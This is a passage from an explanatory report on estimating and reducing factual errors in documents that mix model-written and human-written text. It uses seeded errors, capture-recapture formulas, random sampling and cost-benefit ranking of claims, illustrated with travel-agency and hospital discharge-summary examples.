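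The broadest remedy is to check every claim, whoever wrote it. Laban and colleagues propose this as future work because their first study found errors in manually edited emails. They suggest that a model with access to a search engine could do a first round of checks and cite its sources. Checking every claim would also cover text from outside chatbots and claims that have lost their labels. It could find sentences that an edit made false, if the reviewer compared them with the rest of the document. It would still miss information that should be in the document but isn't.

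The extra time needed to check every claim depends on how much of the document is traced. If a report contains 500 claims and 300 of them are traced, checking all 500 at InkSync's average of 44 seconds would take 6.1 hours instead of 3.7. A model could reduce this time by doing part of the checking. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems found 45–50% of the errors that researchers had planted in scientific papers. An obvious error apparently didn't distract the systems from others in the same paper. Their detection rate was 4.9 percentage points lower when another error was blatant rather than clear, but the difference could be due to chance.

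If such a system found 47% of the 30 errors outside traced text in the report with 100 errors, and the reviewer confirmed them all, the total would rise from 36 to about 50. This is optimistic, because some of the 30 would be omissions, which models rarely detect. The reviewer would also have to deal with false alarms. People and models can disagree widely about what counts as an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* mentions a study in five countries in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-generated medical notes and an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the automatic reviewer may have flagged harmless details.

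## Estimating what an audit missed and deciding what to check

Nobody knows how many errors a real document contains. If a reviewer at the travel agency corrects 14 errors in a long brochure, those could be nearly all of them or fewer than half. Software engineers have the same problem with programs and specifications, and two of their methods for estimating the total also apply to text.

### Planting known errors

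Suppose a colleague puts ten false statements into a copy of the brochure and keeps a list of them. The reviewer, who hasn't seen the list, finds seven of the ten and 14 real errors. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found about 70% of the real errors too, and the estimated total is

$$\frac{14}{7/10} = 20$$

About six real errors therefore remain. Afterwards, the colleague uses the list to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

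Harlan Mills proposed this method for software testing in 1972. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites the main objection, by Musa and colleagues, that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. If the reviewer actually found only half of the real errors, the brochure contained 28, and 14 remain.

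Planted errors can be much easier to find than real ones. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words in Japanese newspaper articles without looking anything up. It reached an F1 score of 52.0% on errors that software had planted by replacing words, but only 16.9% on 147 real errors for which the newspaper had printed corrections. Those real errors were probably harder than average because the newspaper's editors had already missed them. The same is probably true of the errors left for an audit, since the author has already removed the most obvious mistakes.

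The measured detection rate also depends on which kinds of errors are planted. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the coding agent Claude Code, given detailed instructions, found 91.1% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers but only 26.7% of the misrepresented citations. An organisation that planted only numerical errors would conclude that this reviewer catches about nine errors in ten. If the real errors were half numerical and half misrepresented citations, it would catch about 59% of them.

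Reusing real errors is safer. In the documents that Briand and colleagues studied, the experimenters had put back mistakes that people made while developing those documents. The travel agency could likewise collect the errors that customers report and plant similar ones in later brochures.

The colleague must also decide where to plant the errors. If all ten are in the model's text, the 70% covers only machine-introduced errors. Planting some in the author's text as well shows how many errors reviewers catch outside the marked text. In an editor like InkSync, the colleague should insert errors in the model's text as accepted edits, because a digit typed into a highlighted price would have no highlight, which would reveal the error.

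Ten planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. Finding seven is compatible with a true catch rate from 35% to 93%, so the brochure could have contained from 15 to 40 errors. If reviewers got the same result in each of ten audits, the range would narrow to about 18 to 23 errors per document. Planting errors regularly may also keep reviewers attentive when real errors are rare. Radar surveillance systems show their operators artificial aircraft for the same reason.

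### Comparing two independent reviewers

The second method, *capture-recapture*, comes from biology. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many of a second catch have marks. For documents, two reviewers search the same text separately. If the first finds $n_1$ errors, the second finds $n_2$, and they have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

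Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second reviewer found six of the first one's 12, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. At that rate, the second reviewer's 10 errors are half of the total, so there are 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so both missed the other four.

Engineers have used the method for software inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. To test its accuracy, Briand and colleagues used data from experiments at NASA, in which software professionals searched requirements documents that each contained 15 to 29 known errors. Briand and colleagues grouped the individual results into teams of different sizes and compared the estimate for each team with the true number of errors.

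With two inspectors, three standard versions of the method gave median estimates that were 36–52% too low. The version that makes the same assumptions as the simple formula was 45% too low, so it would typically estimate 11 errors in a document that has 20. Briand and colleagues conclude that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For larger teams, they recommend a version that allows some errors to be harder to find than others. Multiplying the estimates by a fixed correction didn't solve the problem, because it made estimates that had been about right too high.

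The estimates are too low because both reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. Suppose a document has ten obvious errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds ten errors, and 8.2 of them are the same. The formula then gives a total of 10 × 10 / 8.2 ≈ 12 errors. Together the reviewers have found almost that many, but about eight of the 20 errors remain unfound.

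Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single number. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the method to count a type of betting market, gives a version of the formula for small samples, together with its variance:

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat N)=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}$$

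If one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and six of these are the same, the estimated total is 19.4 errors, with a standard error of 3.0. The 95% range is about 14 to 25. The reviewers have already found 16 different errors, so this range implies that between zero and nine remain. It accounts for chance, but not for the reviewers' tendency to find the same easy errors.

Few organisations will pay four people to review a brochure. AI reviewers would be cheaper, but they often make the same mistakes as each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. An error that every reviewer misses doesn't appear in any of the formula's counts.

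### When both reviewers follow the same marks

Provenance marks make the two reviewers even less independent. Take the earlier example of a report with 100 errors, 70 of them in traced text. Two reviewers check only the marked passages, and each catches 52% of the errors there, or 36.4 on average. If they work independently, they have 18.9 errors in common, and the formula gives

$$\frac{36.4 \times 36.4}{18.9} \approx 70$$

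This is the correct number for the traced text, but it omits the other 30 errors. If each reviewer also catches 20% of the errors elsewhere, the estimate rises to 89, which is still too low. These figures are optimistic because they assume all errors in traced text are equally hard to find.

One remedy is to show the marks to only one reviewer. Suppose the other reads the plain document and catches 40% of the errors everywhere, 28 in traced text and 12 elsewhere. The two then have 14.6 errors in common, and the estimate is 36.4 × 40 / 14.6 ≈ 100. The formula works here because the second reviewer is equally likely to find every error. This is never true of real reviewers, but the marks no longer distort the result.

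### Sampling the unmarked text

A more direct remedy is to check a random sample of the unmarked claims. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems that grade other AI systems, recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities. If every unmarked claim has a one-in-five chance of selection, each error in the sample represents about five in the unmarked text.

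Suppose a report has 200 unmarked claims. Software picks 40 at random, and a reviewer finds that two are wrong, which gives an estimate of ten errors in all 200. At InkSync's average of 44 seconds per check, this takes about half an hour, though the reviewer should spend longer on difficult claims, since any error they fail to recognise lowers the estimate. The software has to make the selection because a reviewer who picks whatever looks suspicious will find more errors than a random sample would contain, making the estimate too high.

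A single sample gives only a rough estimate. Two errors in a sample of 40 claims are compatible with anything from two to about 30 errors in all 200, and a sample with no errors is compatible with a dozen. An organisation would therefore have to combine samples from many documents. It could also have a second person recheck a random selection of the marked passages that reviewers labelled "Verified", to estimate how often reviewers approve false statements. Neither sample would reveal missing information.

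### When checking the marked text first pays off

A reviewer who can't check everything has to choose. Suppose a document has 100 claims from a model and 100 from the author, and the reviewer has time for 50 checks. The table gives the average number of errors among the 50 claims:

| Share of the model's claims that are wrong | Share of the author's claims that are wrong | 50 marked claims | 50 random claims | 50 unmarked claims |
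|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

At 6% and 2%, checking marked claims finds 50% more errors than checking at random. In the last row it finds a third fewer, so the reviewer would find the most errors by checking the author's own claims.

Even in the first row, the benefit to the reader is modest. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate that remains in unreviewed material:

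$$\text{remaining error rate} = \pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

Here $\pi$ is the error rate before the review, $R$ is the share of errors caught and $b$ is the share of material reviewed. The document has eight errors in 200 claims, so $\pi$ is 4%, and 50 checks make $b$ 25%. Checking at random catches two errors and leaves six in the 150 unchecked claims, an error rate of 4%. Checking marked claims instead catches three and leaves five, a rate of 3.3%.

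### Are models' claims wrong more often?

The best comparisons of model-written and human-written text of the same kind come from hospitals. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing who had written them. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors each, and the physician-written ones 1.82. The model, GPT-4, is now very old, and the counts include omissions, which no mark would highlight.

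Other studies found a smaller difference or the opposite. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital in 2025 and found no significant difference in correctness, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) studied 401 stays in an Indian intensive care unit for newborns. The model's summaries had fewer omissions, unsupported statements and contradictions than the clinicians'. The evidence from this second study is weaker because GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries and also graded them, and the researchers had refined its instructions over 15 rounds.

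Model developers publish error rates per claim, but without a human comparison. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it reported that 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims in ordinary ChatGPT use were incorrect, compared with 4.5% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Later that year, according to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, OpenAI put the error rate at 0.8% for GPT-5.2 and 1.1% for GPT-5's reasoning version. The two rates for the same GPT-5 model, 4.5% and 1.1%, presumably differ because the tests did.

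Test conditions also matter for newer models. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra are the highest the model achieved at any effort setting, so an office that uses a faster setting may see more errors.

None of this gives the travel agency the two numbers it needs, so it would have to check random samples of both kinds of text. To have an 80% chance of telling 6% from 2%, it would need to check about 370 claims from each kind of text, which would take nine hours at 44 seconds per claim. Telling 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 claims from each.

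The agency can spread this work over its normal audits. If a reviewer uses 40 of the 50 checks on marked claims and ten on random unmarked ones, they find 2.6 errors on average, at error rates of 6% for marked claims and 2% for unmarked ones. Checking only marked claims would find three. But each document then adds ten claims to the agency's estimate, and the agency would notice if its staff began to make more errors than the model.

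People and models also make different kinds of errors. Iwamoto and colleagues classified the mistakes reported in 234 newspaper corrections. Some were names written with the wrong characters, numbers with the wrong number of digits (2 tons instead of 20,000), or wrong units (barrels instead of gallons). They found only one error of these three kinds among 620 false answers from two collections of model errors. GPT-5.4 was relatively good at spotting planted errors in units and digits, so software could scan the author's text for those while the reviewer checks other claims.

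### Ranking claims within the marked text

Origin is a crude guide to what to check because claims with the same origin can differ greatly in how likely they are to be wrong. One way to separate them is by the new-information flag. Suppose 40 of the model's 100 claims are flagged as new, and these include five of its six errors. Checking those 40 and a random ten of the others would find about 5.2 errors on average, compared with three if all 50 were chosen at random from the model's claims.

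Errors also differ in the harm they do. The physicians who compared the discharge summaries rated each error's potential harm from 0 to 7, with averages of 1.35 for the model's errors and 1.34 for the physicians' errors. Only six of the model's roughly 290 errors and five of the physicians' roughly 180 scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible. A reviewer could therefore catch many errors but still miss the few most harmful ones, which the marks wouldn't help to identify.

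A reviewer can combine these considerations by estimating the benefit of a check per minute:

$$v = \frac{p \times h \times r}{t}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the claim is wrong, $h$ is the cost if it is, $r$ is the chance that the reviewer recognises the error, and $t$ is the time the check takes. The following values are invented, with $r$ set to 1:

| Claim in the email | Chance that it is wrong | Cost of an error | Minutes to check | Benefit per minute |
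|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure time of the flight | 1% | €400 | 0.5 | €8.00 |
| No visa required | 2% | €1,000 | 3 | €6.67 |
| Museum entry price | 5% | €20 | 1 | €1.00 |
| Year the museum opened | 5% | €1 | 1 | €0.05 |

The two claims most likely to be wrong come last. Instead of calculating this for every sentence, the agency could set a fixed order for types of claims, with travel times and entry rules first, whoever wrote them.

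Reviewers shouldn't order their checks by ease alone, or they would keep confirming simple facts such as opening hours and never get to the difficult claims. They can leave some of the easy work to software. In the benchmark of AI peer reviewers, the best systems found 91% of numerical errors in both astrophysics and machine learning papers. For citation errors, the best results were 47% in astrophysics and 60% in machine learning. Reviewers' time is therefore better spent opening the cited sources than checking arithmetic.

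A reviewer can also change the order of checks during the audit. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about a set of documents and found errors in 12 of 40 answers. Faulty answers averaged four errors for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. A reviewer who finds one false claim should therefore check the other claims from the same response next. These may be pages apart in the document, but the reviewer can find them using a trace that links each passage to its request.
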